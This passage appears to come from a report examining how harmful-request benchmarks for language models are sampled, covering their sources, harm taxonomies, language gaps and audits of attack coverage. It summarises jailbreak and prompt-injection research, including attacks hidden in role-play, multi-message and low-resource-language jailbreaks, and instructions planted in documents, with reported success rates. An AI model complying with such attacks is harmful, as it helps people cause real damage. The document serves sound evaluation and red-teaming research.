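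Real polls rarely meet the ideal either. Bailey points out that some high-profile political polls get answers from only 1% or 2% of the people they contact, so even a random list of contacts doesn't produce a random sample. Brick replies in effect that such polls have still given nearly unbiased results over the years and that the distinction still matters. A pollster with a low response rate knows whom she tried to reach and can compare those who answered with those who didn't, but a benchmark builder usually has no record of the requests missing from the set.

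### What statisticians allow without a random sample

Surveys of web volunteers are cheap, so statisticians have worked hard on how to use them. Baker and colleagues concluded that a non-random sample can support conclusions about a population if researchers use an explicit model, state its assumptions and, where possible, show what happens if those assumptions fail. They ruled out methods with no theoretical basis.

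*Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* (Chen, Li and Wu, 2018) sets out one such model. It needs a second sample, drawn at random from the population of interest. This reference sample only has to record some characteristics that the first sample also records, and it can leave out the outcome. The shared characteristics might be age and education for people, or topic, language and length for harmful requests.

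Applied to a benchmark, the method would use the two samples to estimate how likely each request was to enter the benchmark, given its characteristics, and then weight the request by the inverse of that chance. If fraud made up 5% of the benchmark and 40% of the reference sample, each fraud request would count eight times. A further model predicts the outcome from the same characteristics, and the combined estimate is reliable in large samples if either model is correct. All this rests on three assumptions, and existing datasets strain each of them:

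- Among requests with the same characteristics, entry into the benchmark has nothing to do with whether the model complies. StrongREJECT violates this for the models whose refusals decided which requests got in.
- Every request in the population had some chance of entry. Requests about child abuse had none in several datasets, and no weighting can restore what is entirely absent.
- One request's entry doesn't affect another's. This is doubtful for AdvBench, whose builders had a model write requests in batches of ten.

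The larger obstacle is that none of the six benchmarks described earlier comes with a random sample of real harmful requests that anyone could use to weight it.

Bailey and Brick note that a non-random sample may serve well when the population is known to be very homogeneous in the relevant respect. If a model were equally likely to refuse every harmful request, any selection of requests would give the right refusal rate. The gap between AdvBench and HarmBench in Golchin and Wetter's results suggests that the likelihood of refusal varies between requests.

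Researchers may still report some measure of precision for a non-random sample. Guidance from AAPOR (2016) lists four approaches, one of which is to apply the formula for a random sample. AAPOR's *TI Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) requires such figures to come with a definition and a detailed description. A benchmark paper could follow this rule by writing that its margin is 1.7 points if one treats the 400 requests as a random draw from a hypothetical population of similar requests. However, Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the 445 benchmark papers they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

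### Where the requests came from

Whether a benchmark's requests can represent a wider population depends largely on how its builders got them. Across benchmarks of all kinds, Bean and colleagues found that 43.3% included items written by hand for the benchmark, 42.6% reused items from existing benchmarks and 31.2% included items generated by language models. Many did more than one of these. Convenience sampling, or using whatever data is easily available, was used at least in part by 39.3%, and only 7.0% relied on random sampling alone. Random sampling requires a body of material that the builders can define and search, such as passages in a database of academic papers, and no comparable archive of criminal intentions exists.

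*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024, including many on social bias and other topics besides refusal. Seventy of the datasets (48.6%) were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who published them.

For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4 summarize the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, and several of them then wrote requests guided by the summary. The policies helped the requests cover a range of topics, but the selection within each topic depended on what a few machine-learning researchers imagined a criminal might ask.

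A language model wrote most of AdvBench. According to the appendix of *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the researchers wrote 50 harmful requests themselves. They then repeatedly showed five of these, picked at random, to a version of the open model Vicuna that had no safety training, and asked it for ten more. AdvBench therefore represents what one 2023 model produced when it imitated 50 examples. Anyone could repeat this procedure, but it does not correspond to any population of users.

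Later papers have misdescribed how AdvBench was made. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) calls it "hand-curated by the authors". *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) mentions that a model was used, but says the model generated ten new requests for each handwritten one.

Model-written requests have become common. The SafetyPrompts review covers 102 datasets released since 2023, and language models wrote 21 of them in full, most often a version of GPT-3.5. Researchers usually check the output, but checks can fail. For MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 requests, a model wrote 20 requests per category and the researchers reviewed them. Souly and colleagues still found that the set included a question about using marijuana edibles, which are legal in many places and which GPT-4 readily discusses.

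When a model writes the requests, its source material can also limit the sample. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a test for systems that look up documents before answering, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write harmful questions that Wikipedia articles could answer. This suits the test's purpose, but it meant dropping whole categories, including privacy, because they fit a public encyclopedia poorly. The remaining 987 questions can't represent requests for information that Wikipedia doesn't hold.

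Some researchers have recruited other people to write the requests. One well-known collection, by Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, holds 38,961 conversations in which crowdworkers tried to get a model to misbehave. A large group can think of more kinds of request than a research team can. But a crowdworker paid to make a model misbehave will try whatever seems likely to work, such as provoking it into an insult, while a fraudster wants help with a particular fraud.

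### Requests from chat logs

Logs of real conversations come closest to the population of requests that users send. The best-known public ones are WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which each hold about a million conversations. WildChat comes from people who let researchers publish their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT, and LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where visitors try out different models. ToxicChat, a smaller set for training content filters, uses questions that visitors typed into an online demo of Vicuna.

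Röttger and colleagues found very few safety datasets built from such natural use. A dataset can also take jailbreak tactics from real users but not the requests themselves. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes how, for WildJailbreak, two language models disguised existing harmful requests using between two and seven tactics that people had used in the wild.

Published logs also miss a good deal:

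- Someone who gets two refusals and switches to a model without safety training leaves two requests in the log. The rest of the conversation, possibly the worst of it, happens elsewhere.
- Private services don't appear. These include company chatbots, paid accounts and models that people run on their own computers. A careful criminal has good reason to prefer the last of these to a website that publishes its visitors' conversations.
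- Providers may block the most harmful requests or suspend the senders before anything reaches a log, and publishers may remove more before release.

Even with a complete log, someone has to find the harmful requests in it. Kawano and colleagues point out that human graders often see conversations only because of a complaint or an automatic flag, and that conversations selected this way are usually not a probability sample. For example, a filter that looks for alarming words would miss a politely worded question from someone skilled at poisoning people.

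A log is still valuable because it shows that real people sent these requests and roughly how they worded them. It supports claims about the users of one service in one period better than any handwritten set. It is weakest as evidence about people able to do serious damage, because they are few and have the most reason to avoid appearing in it.

### Descent from AdvBench

Many builders avoid these difficulties by taking requests from older datasets. In Röttger and colleagues' review, 10 of the 43 safety datasets from 2023 (23.3%) reused existing data, compared with 34 of the 59 from 2024 (57.6%). Ten of those 34 consisted entirely of older material. Röttger and colleagues see the increase as a sign that the field is maturing. It also means the newer datasets carry over some of the choices made in building the older ones.

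Many refusal-testing benchmarks trace back to AdvBench. The table shows the links for four of the benchmarks introduced earlier and for two collections from 2026. The first is the pool of harmful requests in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026), which adjusts the difficulty of a test to the model. The second is from *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), which studies refusal across languages.

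| Collection | Inherited | New |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 200 of 510 requests modelled on AdvBench and a 2023 competition | The other 310 |
| StrongREJECT | 10% from AdvBench, 20% from other earlier sources | 70% |
| JailbreakBench | 18% from AdvBench, 27% from HarmBench and the same competition | 55% |
| SORRY-Bench | Drew on ten earlier datasets, including AdvBench; 26 of 440 requests identical to earlier ones | Most of the rest new or reworded |
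| Wang and colleagues | 360 from AdvBench, 285 from StrongREJECT, 200 from HarmBench | 30 |
| *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* | 82 from AdvBench, 288 from HarmBench | None |

Golchin and Wetter count over 5,700 papers that cite AdvBench, HarmBench or their main derivatives. Good results on several of these sets, such as AdvBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, are weaker evidence than they look, because some of the requests are the same and others follow the same pattern. A topic that neither the AdvBench researchers nor their model produced could be missing from all three.

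Benchmark builders can reuse earlier requests carefully. For SORRY-Bench, Xie and colleagues filtered the requests they took from earlier sets, rewrote them in a common style and added requests where those sets had too few. Chao and colleagues made sure that every request in JailbreakBench was unique and that a model could fulfil it in text, but they also call their hundred requests "representative" without naming a population that the requests represent. Baker and colleagues cite the survey statistician Leslie Kish's old complaint that "representation" has no precise meaning, and benchmark papers often use the word as loosely as the surveys he had in mind.

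The mix of requests can also change after they are copied. The multilingual study began with a pool of 370 requests, sampled 300, kept 245 after a consensus check and analysed 190. None of the 53 copyright requests in the pool reached the analysis. Requests on chemical and biological topics fell from 28 to 3, while AdvBench's share rose from 22% to 29%. A failure rate for those 190 requests would therefore cover almost no chemistry or biology, although the pool had a category for it.

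## Harm taxonomies as a plan for sampling

Benchmark builders can keep a topic from vanishing in this way by deciding beforehand how many requests it should get. They usually do this with a harm taxonomy, a list of categories, often with subcategories, for sorting harmful requests. Pollsters would call each category a stratum, a part of the population that they sample separately. A pollster who worries that a poll about the tram line will reach too few people over 80 can divide the city by age and interview 100 people in each age group.

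A proper stratified sample needs groups that don't overlap and that together include everyone, followed by a random draw within each group. The estimate for the whole population is then

$$\hat p=\sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h$$

where $W_h$ is group $h$'s share of the population and $\hat p_h$ is the rate the pollster found in it. Benchmark builders can't make the random draw and seldom know the shares, so they fill each category with whatever requests they have collected or thought of.

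How much the division helps depends on how alike the requests in a category are. If a model complies with a share $p_h$ of the requests in category $h$ and a share $p$ of all requests, the variation between single requests splits into two parts:

$$p(1-p)=\underbrace{\sum_h W_h\,p_h(1-p_h)}_{\text{within categories}}+\underbrace{\sum_h W_h\,(p_h-p)^2}_{\text{between categories}}$$

When every category has its correct share of a random sample, only differences within categories add to the sampling error. Suppose half of all requests about sex ask for advice, which a model gives 90% of the time, and half ask for pornography, which it never writes. Putting advice and pornography in separate categories would remove 82% of the variance. Grouping the same requests by length would probably remove very little.

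### Where the categories come from

Some benchmark builders take their categories from the usage policies of AI companies, as Mazeika and colleagues did for HarmBench. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) presents a larger taxonomy, based on eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China and 16 policies from nine AI developers. The researchers read each document line by line and recorded every risk named in it, without using language models, which might have invented some. They grouped the resulting 314 specific risks into 45 broader categories, then 16, then 4. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) turns the taxonomy into a test with 5,694 prompts. Three earlier benchmarks had covered between 26% and 71% of the 45 categories.

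According to Ghosh and colleagues, an MLCommons working group chose the 12 hazards behind AILuminate by consensus. Anyone could join the group, but most participants were researchers and engineers. They wanted a minimum standard that would make sense in every region. Each hazard's definition separates acceptable replies from unacceptable ones. For example, a reply counts as defamation only if it is verifiably false and likely to damage a living person's reputation. Companies can leave out sexual content and specialized advice where these do no harm.

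Other builders merge existing lists. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combines nine datasets under 19 categories, then reduces these to 15, partly by joining categories that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025) draws on AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and a fourth benchmark, and sorts 342 requests into 12 categories. Its category sizes depend on how many requests survived several rounds of filtering, so the taxonomy serves more to describe the sample than to plan it. For *SafetyFlow* (2025), a language-model agent generated the categories.

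| Taxonomy | Source of the categories | Narrowest categories | Average prompts in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AIR-Bench 2024* | Government and company policies | 314 | About 18 |
| AILuminate | Consensus of a working group | 12 | About 2,000 |
| SORRY-Bench | Ten earlier datasets, revised by hand | 44 | 10 |
| *TeleAI-Safety* | Earlier benchmarks | 12 | 28.5 |
| *SafetyFlow* | A language-model agent | 265 | About 88 |

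Even lists of the same length can divide harm differently. TeleAI-Safety has categories for political risk and commercial violations, which AILuminate lacks. AILuminate has separate categories for suicide, defamation and weapons of mass destruction, and TeleAI-Safety doesn't. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) found at least ten labelling schemes that don't correspond to one another. To compare datasets, the researchers had to map all the labels to six categories of their own, which they call "a documented judgment, not a measurement". They kept the original labels so that readers who disagree can redo the mapping.

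The designers of a taxonomy also choose its level of detail. *Opir* (2026), a project on filters for harmful text, divides 16 top-level categories into 126 subcategories and then into 854 labels, a few of them for harmless material. Violence, self-harm, sexual content, child safety and bias each have 5 subcategories and 30 labels. These subjects are unlikely to divide naturally into the same number of parts, so the equal numbers probably reflect a template.

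### The SORRY-Bench study

Xie and colleagues built SORRY-Bench because they thought earlier datasets used categories that were too broad and gave some topics far more attention than others. A category such as "illegal activities" mixes tax fraud with drug use, and its meaning varies with each country's laws. Narrower categories would also let a company ignore the ones it didn't care about. For example, one company might let its chatbot give legal advice while another considered this too risky.

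They combined the categories of ten earlier datasets and broke up the vague ones. GPT-4 then assigned each request from those datasets to a category, or to "Others" if the right category was unclear or none fitted. Four of the researchers read every request in "Others" and decided whether to add a category or split an existing one. They repeated the process until all four agreed that the list needed no more changes. The final list has 44 categories in four domains: hate speech, help with crimes, potentially inappropriate topics and unqualified advice.

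Sorting the old requests this way showed that many were about system intrusion, fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes, but few were about self-harm, crimes against animals and violations of personal privacy. There were about a third as many requests on self-harm as on fraud. A model could therefore have got a good score on the combined datasets despite handling self-harm badly.

To correct this, nine students and researchers each took about five categories and collected ten requests per category. After half an hour of training, they could choose from 3,656 old requests, edit them, or write new ones with the help of search engines and AI assistants. They were told to collect specific requests on varied themes, phrased as commands and with clear unsafe intent, and to leave out questions that a model could answer safely, such as why humanity should not be eliminated.

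The researchers tested 56 models on the resulting 440 requests. On average, the models complied with 9% to 11% of requests in the categories for harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes. Most gave legal advice freely, and only Gemini 1.5 Flash refused all ten requests for it. A single average over a few broad categories would have hidden these differences.

When Wang and colleagues pooled three benchmarks, they found no requests about privacy or self-harm. A quota of ten requests per category prevents such gaps for every category on the list. But calling the old datasets imbalanced assumes that the 44 categories should have equal numbers of requests. If Xie and colleagues had split fraud into five categories and kept self-harm as one, each kind of fraud might have looked underrepresented. The old proportions might suit a benchmark of typical use, if users ask about fraud more often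 than about self-harm.

The way harms are divided into categories also determines how many requests each domain gets. SORRY-Bench has 30 requests in three separate categories for promoting political beliefs, ethical beliefs and religion, but only ten in the single category that covers drugs, bombs, guns, and biological and nuclear weapons. Inappropriate topics and unqualified advice make up 20 of the 44 categories. A model that refused all requests involving crime or hate speech and complied with everything else would therefore have a failure rate of 45%, and its failures would include helping a landlord draft a lease for a house in New Jersey.

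### Ten requests about fraud

SORRY-Bench puts money laundering, tax evasion and false advertising in other categories, but its fraud category still has to cover phishing, romance scams, fake charities, false invoices, lottery letters, bogus job offers, rental scams, insurance fraud, pyramid schemes, counterfeit shops, calls from fake technicians and messages from a supposed relative in trouble. A fraudster may want help choosing victims, writing to them, faking a document or website, or moving the money. Twelve kinds of fraud and four stages make 48 combinations. One request can cover more than one stage, as in the example from Xie and colleagues that asks for a lottery letter and an untraceable way to collect the fee. Even if a few requests did this, ten would leave most of the combinations untested.

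The next table shows what could happen with an invented model and an invented set of ten requests.

| Stage of the fraud | Requests in the set | Model's true failure rate at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing victims | 1 | 10% |
| Writing to them | 7 | 2% |
| Faking a document or website | 2 | 10% |
| Moving the money | 0 | 50% |

The expected failure rate on these ten requests is 4.4%, but the average over the four stages is 18%. The model's worst weakness doesn't show up. A reader who checked the benchmark's coverage would see ten requests for fraud, as for every other category, and would have no reason to suspect a gap.

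Gaps like this may be systematic. A scam letter is easy to think of and has an obvious purpose, but a question about moving money between accounts may look like ordinary banking. A collector who must find requests with a clear unsafe intent therefore has reason to skip the banking question. Because all nine collectors followed the same instructions, the same kind of request could be missing from many categories.

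Models can respond differently to different kinds of request within a broad category. SORRY-Bench separates requests for advice on adult content from requests to write sexually explicit material. GPT-4o complied with most of the former and refused all of the latter, which matched OpenAI's published rules at the time. If both had been in one "sexual content" category, GPT-4o's failure rate there would have depended mainly on how many of each the collectors happened to include. *AIR-Bench 2024* also reports that refusal varied between subtypes of hate speech and of self-injury.

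Ten requests per category would be too few to show reliable refusal even if someone could draw them at random. A model that helps with a quarter of all fraud requests would still refuse ten random ones about 6% of the time. If it helped with a quarter of the requests in each of SORRY-Bench's 44 categories, it would refuse all ten in two or three categories on average. In 41 of the categories, at least one of the 56 models refused all ten requests. With so many models, some of these perfect records are likely to be luck, which weakens them as evidence of reliable refusal.

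More prompts per category would make the sample depend less on luck but would not guarantee variety. AILuminate has about 2,000 prompts on nonviolent crimes, a hazard category that includes labour trafficking, fraud, arson, drug making, illegal guns and hacking. MLCommons told its suppliers to spread prompts evenly across the 12 hazards and checked the prompts for variety, but Ghosh and colleagues describe no quotas for the crimes within a hazard.

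The number of requests a benchmark needs grows quickly as its categories are split further. Ten requests for each of Opir's labels would take more than 8,000 requests, and many of the labels could be split again. For sampling, a builder should split a category when its parts have different failure rates and can stop when they don't. Policies and laws divide harms by subject or offence, which may have little to do with where a model's behaviour changes.

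### Overlapping and unstable categories

If harms fell into natural groups, researchers who started from different datasets should find roughly the same ones. In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) looked for such groups among the prompts in five datasets: AILuminate, AEGIS 2.0, WildGuardMix, BeaverTails and a set from the company Gretel. One program represented each prompt as a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings got similar lists. A second program reduced each list to a point on a flat map, and a third divided the points into clusters.

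To judge the clusters, they used the silhouette score. For each point $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster and $b(i)$ its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The score is

$$s(i)=\frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max(a(i),\,b(i))}$$

The silhouette score is close to 1 for a point deep inside a tight, separate cluster and close to 0 for a point on the border between clusters. The best combination of methods scored about 0.47 on average, which suggests that the groups are visible but their boundaries are blurred. Bennion and colleagues settled on six clusters and concluded that safety benchmarks naturally divide into six categories of harm.

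The evidence for the number six is weak. The clustering program returns as many clusters as the user asks for, and one of the two methods for choosing the number suggested five. Reducing the data to a two-dimensional map loses information and can distort distances, so 0.47 describes the map better than it describes the original prompts. GPT-4 generated the cluster names from only four prompts per cluster, and the paper lists five names for the six clusters. The sample size was based on 85% confidence instead of the usual 95%.

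In AILuminate's own paper, the same type of clustering program divided that benchmark's prompts alone into 13 clusters, more than twice the number for all five datasets together. GPT-4 gave the clusters only 11 different labels, using "violent crimes" and "intellectual property" twice each. The number of clusters seems to depend on the data and settings at least as much as on the nature of harm.

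Bennion and colleagues also found that datasets concentrate on different topics, with Gretel's prompts heavy on privacy and WildGuardMix's on self-harm. This finding depends less on the exact number of clusters. But those two datasets have much longer prompts, with medians above 700 characters compared with 55 to 136 in the other three, so the clusters may partly reflect style.

Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, looked for overlap between the 44 categories of SORRY-Bench. They averaged the embedding vectors of the prompts in each category and compared the averages using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The closest pairs were system intrusion and malware code, at 0.289, and promoting political beliefs and promoting extremism, at 0.273. The average over all pairs was 0.110.

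The closest categories, system intrusion and malware, are described as "semantically nearly indistinguishable", which is too strong for a similarity of 0.289. They are still much closer than a typical pair, as expected, because SORRY-Bench separates them mainly by whether the user asks for code. Each average is also based on only ten prompts, so replacing a few of them could change the order.

Individual requests show the overlap more clearly. SORRY-Bench's example of a property crime asks how to break into a house, get into the owner's laptop and steal passwords and financial records, so it could equally go under hacking or privacy. Its example of an environmental crime asks for help making a virus that kills plants or animals, which would fit just as well under biological weapons. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't capture requests that involve several risks at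 once. AILuminate's annotators need only decide whether a reply breaks a rule, not which one, so overlap has little effect on the overall verdict.

Overlap between categories is a bigger problem for results by category. If the burglary request moved to privacy, the model's answer would count towards a different failure rate, and with only ten requests per category, one answer accounts for ten percentage points. Overlap also makes the size of each category in the population unclear, because some requests belong to two or three categories.

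Clear definitions can keep this problem small. *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic benchmark that uses the MLCommons hazards, reports strong agreement between annotators on each prompt's category, with kappas of 0.84 to 0.89. Annotators can apply a taxonomy consistently even if it is not the only reasonable way to divide up harm.

### Harms missing from the policies

A taxonomy taken from existing policies can include only harms that somebody has already thought to name. AIR 2024 records risks that a document mentions explicitly, and it leaves out policies from Microsoft, Amazon and others as too general to add any. It also excludes the frameworks that developers use to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, because these track a model's abilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity and don't prohibit particular uses. Excluding them makes sense for a comparison of legal prohibitions,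 but they deal directly with some of the gravest risks.

The number of policies that mention a risk is also a poor guide to how many requests a benchmark should include for it. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* divides the company policies into 13 sets. More than ten of them covered each of the main security risks, while only six explicitly covered AI systems that operate unsafely without human supervision. Companies have much more experience with hackers than with autonomous AI, which could explain the difference regardless of which is more dangerous. OpenAI also made its detailed 2023 rules on security and operational misuse more general in 2024, although the harms had presumably not become simpler.

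Policies can also prohibit content that many people wouldn't consider harmful. Some Chinese rules forbid content that subverts state power or undermines national unity, and the researchers describe the enforcement of such rules as censorship. A benchmark with a category based on these rules would score a model higher for refusing to help a dissident.

Merging earlier datasets has a similar limit. In the SORRY-Bench study, the "Others" category held requests from the earlier datasets that didn't fit the list, but it could not reveal a type of harm missing from all ten. The four researchers' agreement therefore meant only that the taxonomy covered those datasets, not the full range of harmful requests people might send. Xie and colleagues expect new risks to appear and say the list may need regular revision.

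Builders can find some of the missing harms by asking the people affected. *DisaBench* (2026), a benchmark on disability made with a participatory method, has categories such as pity and erasure, which would be unusual in a usage policy. Harms in these categories are also hard to judge. When pairs of annotators decided whether a model's reply was harmful, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.09 for pity and 0.18 for erasure, and it was highest for physical harm and stereotyping. Adding such categories makes a taxonomy more complete, but the failure rates in them will depend heavily on who judges the replies.

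## Languages, attack types and settings that the datasets leave out

Even a complete list of harms would describe only the topic of a request. Someone who wants help faking an invoice may ask in English or in Hausa, a West African language. They may ask outright, hide the request in a role-play, or work towards it over ten harmless-looking messages. The model may only be able to reply, or it may have tools that let it create the document and email it. Who is asking can also matter. A question about lethal doses means something different from a nurse than from someone who has just written that they want to die.

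Any of these features could change whether the model complies, so a tester would ideally sample their combinations, which multiply quickly. Take 12 topics, 10 languages, 6 attack types (counting no attack as one) and 3 settings, say a single message, a long conversation and an assistant with tools. That makes

$$12\times 10\times 6\times 3=2{,}160$$

cells, each a different combination. HarmBench's 400 text requests, sent once each, could fill at most 19% of them. Ten prompts per cell would take 21,600 prompts, and distinguishing four kinds of user would raise that to 86,400.

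Some combinations of language, attack and setting also take far more work to test than others. A program can apply several attacks to the same 400 requests without anyone writing new requests. Adding a language requires fluent speakers, and testing an assistant with tools requires simulated inboxes, files or bank accounts. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, including many on bias and other matters besides refusal, and found that 68% relied on isolated exchanges of one message and one reply.

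### An audit of attack types

In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) at the security company Palo Alto Networks tried to measure how much of the range of known attacks public benchmarks cover. They used a language model to extract named attacks from 932 papers, merged different names for the same attack, and sorted the results into a taxonomy of 507 types. They added 106 of these types themselves because no paper in the collection mentioned them.

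Iyer and colleagues then drew up a matrix of 24 cells, with four rows for the attacker's possible targets and six columns for techniques, grouped by the defence that each one gets round. The techniques include persuasion, disguised wording and planting instructions in documents that the model will read. They placed three main benchmarks in the matrix: HarmBench and two tests of assistants with tools, InjecAgent and AgentDojo.

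| Attacker's target | Cells filled, out of six | Benchmarks that fill them |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | 4, two of them only partly | HarmBench |
| Misuse of the system's tools | 1 | InjecAgent and AgentDojo |
| Private information | 1 | InjecAgent and AgentDojo |
| Disruption of the service | 0 | None |

Together, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo fill at most 6 of the 24 cells (25%), and AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT fill no others. InjecAgent and AgentDojo fill the same two cells in the tables by Iyer and colleagues, who nevertheless state that the three main benchmarks have no cells in common. Of the three, only HarmBench shares no cells with the others.

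The 25% figure depends heavily on the matrix, whose dimensions Iyer and colleagues call "design choices, not natural kinds". The same benchmarks cover three of the four targets and five of the six techniques when targets and techniques are counted separately. Weighting each cell by the number of attack types in it raises coverage to about 80%, because researchers have invented most of their attacks in the area that the benchmarks test. Iyer and colleagues fairly object that this weighting measures research attention rather than danger, but giving every cell the same weight doesn't measure danger either.

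The boundaries between cells are also uncertain. Five of the 24 cells contain none of the 507 attack types, yet InjecAgent and AgentDojo fill one of those five. When a second language model reclassified 200 of the attacks, it put 80.5% of them in the same cell as before.

For claims about refusal, the row for harmful text matters most, and HarmBench covers four of its six cells. A refusal benchmark isn't meant to detect attacks that disrupt a service by making the model waste computing power, and it couldn't, because such an attack can succeed while every answer is correct and harmless. The two empty cells in the harmful-text row are more worrying. One is for attacks on a model's internal workings. Iyer and colleagues cite an attack of this kind that succeeded on 96% of AdvBench's requests, compared with 69% for the suffix attack that benchmarks do include. The other is for instructions planted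 in outside documents, where an attacker would usually have to defeat two defences at once.

### Coverage by language

The matrix doesn't include language, and covering ten languages would turn its 24 cells into 240. Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) reviewed 43 papers on language coverage in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*. Of the datasets in those papers, 89.7% included at least one language from the class with the most digital resources, while only 7.7% included one from the class with almost none. Only 30% of the datasets were explicitly described as containing adversarial examples, so attacks in less common languages are probably even rarer.

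A dataset can also list a language but contain little material in it. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* examined 20 datasets separately for Hausa, Swahili and French. In the table, "original" means that people wrote the material in that language.

| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Original | Original | Original and translated |
| Harassment | Original | Original | Original and translated |
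| Self-harm | None | Adapted translation | Original and translated |
| Extremism | None | Original, in part | Translated |
| Sexual content | Translated | Adapted translation | Original and translated |
| Misinformation | Translated or machine-written | Original | Translated |

The researchers found no Hausa data of any kind with a self-harm label, though a few such requests could sit under a broader label such as physical harm. A language's size doesn't explain every gap. Swahili has original material on misinformation because of a project about an election, while French has none. Most of the translated datasets take their categories from English-language frameworks, so a harm that those frameworks don't name gets no label in the other languages. These findings are somewhat uncertain because only one person assessed each dataset in each language and the search was not exhaustive.

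Four of the seven datasets in the Hausa column consist of social media posts, which can help train a filter but can't test refusal because they aren't requests to a model. The only requests originally written in Hausa are 14 by a single author, about violence against individuals. The refusal rate was near 90% for the English versions and about 40% for the Hausa ones, which is a wide gap but is based on very few requests.

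Gaps in language and conversation length can coincide. In 2023, researchers got unsafe replies to about 83% of their Swahili jailbreak attempts on one model. A follow-up audit in 2026 found that such single-message attacks had largely stopped working, but that attacks spread over several messages in African languages still drew harmful replies 42% to 71% of the time, depending on the model and language. Almost all the Hausa and Swahili safety data with several messages came from one source, written by a language model and translated by a program. Developers may have fixed the weakness that was easy to measure, but the audit can't establish this because nobody outside the companies knows what data they used.

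### Why a translation is not a new sample

The cheapest way to add a language is to translate an English set, and many of the datasets that Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed consist of machine translations. Translating English requests into Hausa is a good way to test whether a model refuses them as reliably in Hausa as in English. But it can't show how the model handles what Hausa speakers ask, because the English set wouldn't include a request about a Nigerian exam board or one that uses a local euphemism for suicide.

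To measure some of what translation misses, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) built *TukaBench*. They translated JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests into seven African languages. They also adapted these requests to African settings by adding local names and institutions, and collected 343 new ones on subjects such as local government and regional conflict. Data collectors in Nigeria wrote the new requests in English. Native speakers of each language then corrected machine translations of them and changed the local details to suit.

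The next table gives the average share of requests that nine models complied with, without any added attack.

| Requests | In English | In Hausa | In Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench originals | 5.8% | 13.9% | 8.6% |
| The same requests adapted to African settings | 17.0% | 18.8% | 17.6% |
| New requests | 22.5% | 20.4% | 21.3% |

Adapting the requests raised the failure rate in English from 5.8% to 17.0%, with increases for all nine models. Translating the original requests into Hausa or Swahili raised the failure rate by less. Much of the weakness therefore lay in the content of the requests, and a tester who only translated JailbreakBench would have missed it.

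Some of the increase may come from the way Akinode and colleagues made the requests. They dropped new requests that GPT-5.2 easily refused, which raises the figure in the bottom row. They didn't filter the adapted requests this way, but some of those may be less clearly harmful than the originals. For example, a request for a guide to cheating in online exams became a question about what tactics schools use to cheat in two Ugandan exams, which a journalist might also want to know.

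Lower refusal in another language doesn't always mean more help for the user. Across 16 models and all three sets of requests, average refusal fell from 78.1% in English to 62.7% in six African languages, but compliance rose only from 15.8% to 17.2%. Answers that missed the point made up most of the difference, often because the model seemed not to understand the request. These figures are rough, since the automatic judge agreed with the majority of three native speakers only 65.1% of the time. A benchmark that counts every reply as either a refusal or a failure would misclassify many of the confused answers. A later model that understands Hausa better might also give real help on some of the requests that confused these models.

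### Known risks and recorded incidents

The gaps described so far are all in features that somebody has thought to list. Yu and colleagues also asked how many benchmarks are designed to find risks that nobody has yet described. They classed 170 of the 210 (81%) as testing only known risks with predetermined triggers. Another 33 were designed to find new forms of familiar risks, and five tested problems well documented elsewhere in machine learning but rarely treated as safety issues. Only two could reveal something wholly unexpected.

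The 81% partly reflects the fact that a benchmark is a fixed set of prompts written in advance. Testing known risks is also useful, even when the tests stay the same. More troubling, only 72 of the benchmarks (34%) include a statement of which risks they leave out, so readers of the others have to work out the gaps themselves.

Since few datasets draw on everyday chatbot use, some researchers have turned to reports of failures. Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, reviewed more than 700 incidents from a public database, social media and the news, and found 68 harmful conversations with good enough records to include. They attributed only 15% of the incidents they analysed to deliberate abuse by a user, 76% to flaws in the model and the rest to technical faults. The most common hazard was false or made-up information, which accounted for more than a third of incidents. Most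 refusal benchmarks would be little help with such cases, because the user wasn't asking for anything harmful.

Incident collections also miss some kinds of harm. Le Jeune and colleagues limited RealHarm to failures that could hurt the company running the chatbot, and almost 90% of the harm they recorded was to reputations. A customer insulted by a chatbot has good reason to post a screenshot, but someone who gets useful advice on poisoning a relative will keep quiet. Le Jeune and colleagues acknowledge the bias towards public reports and warn against treating RealHarm as a quantitative benchmark.

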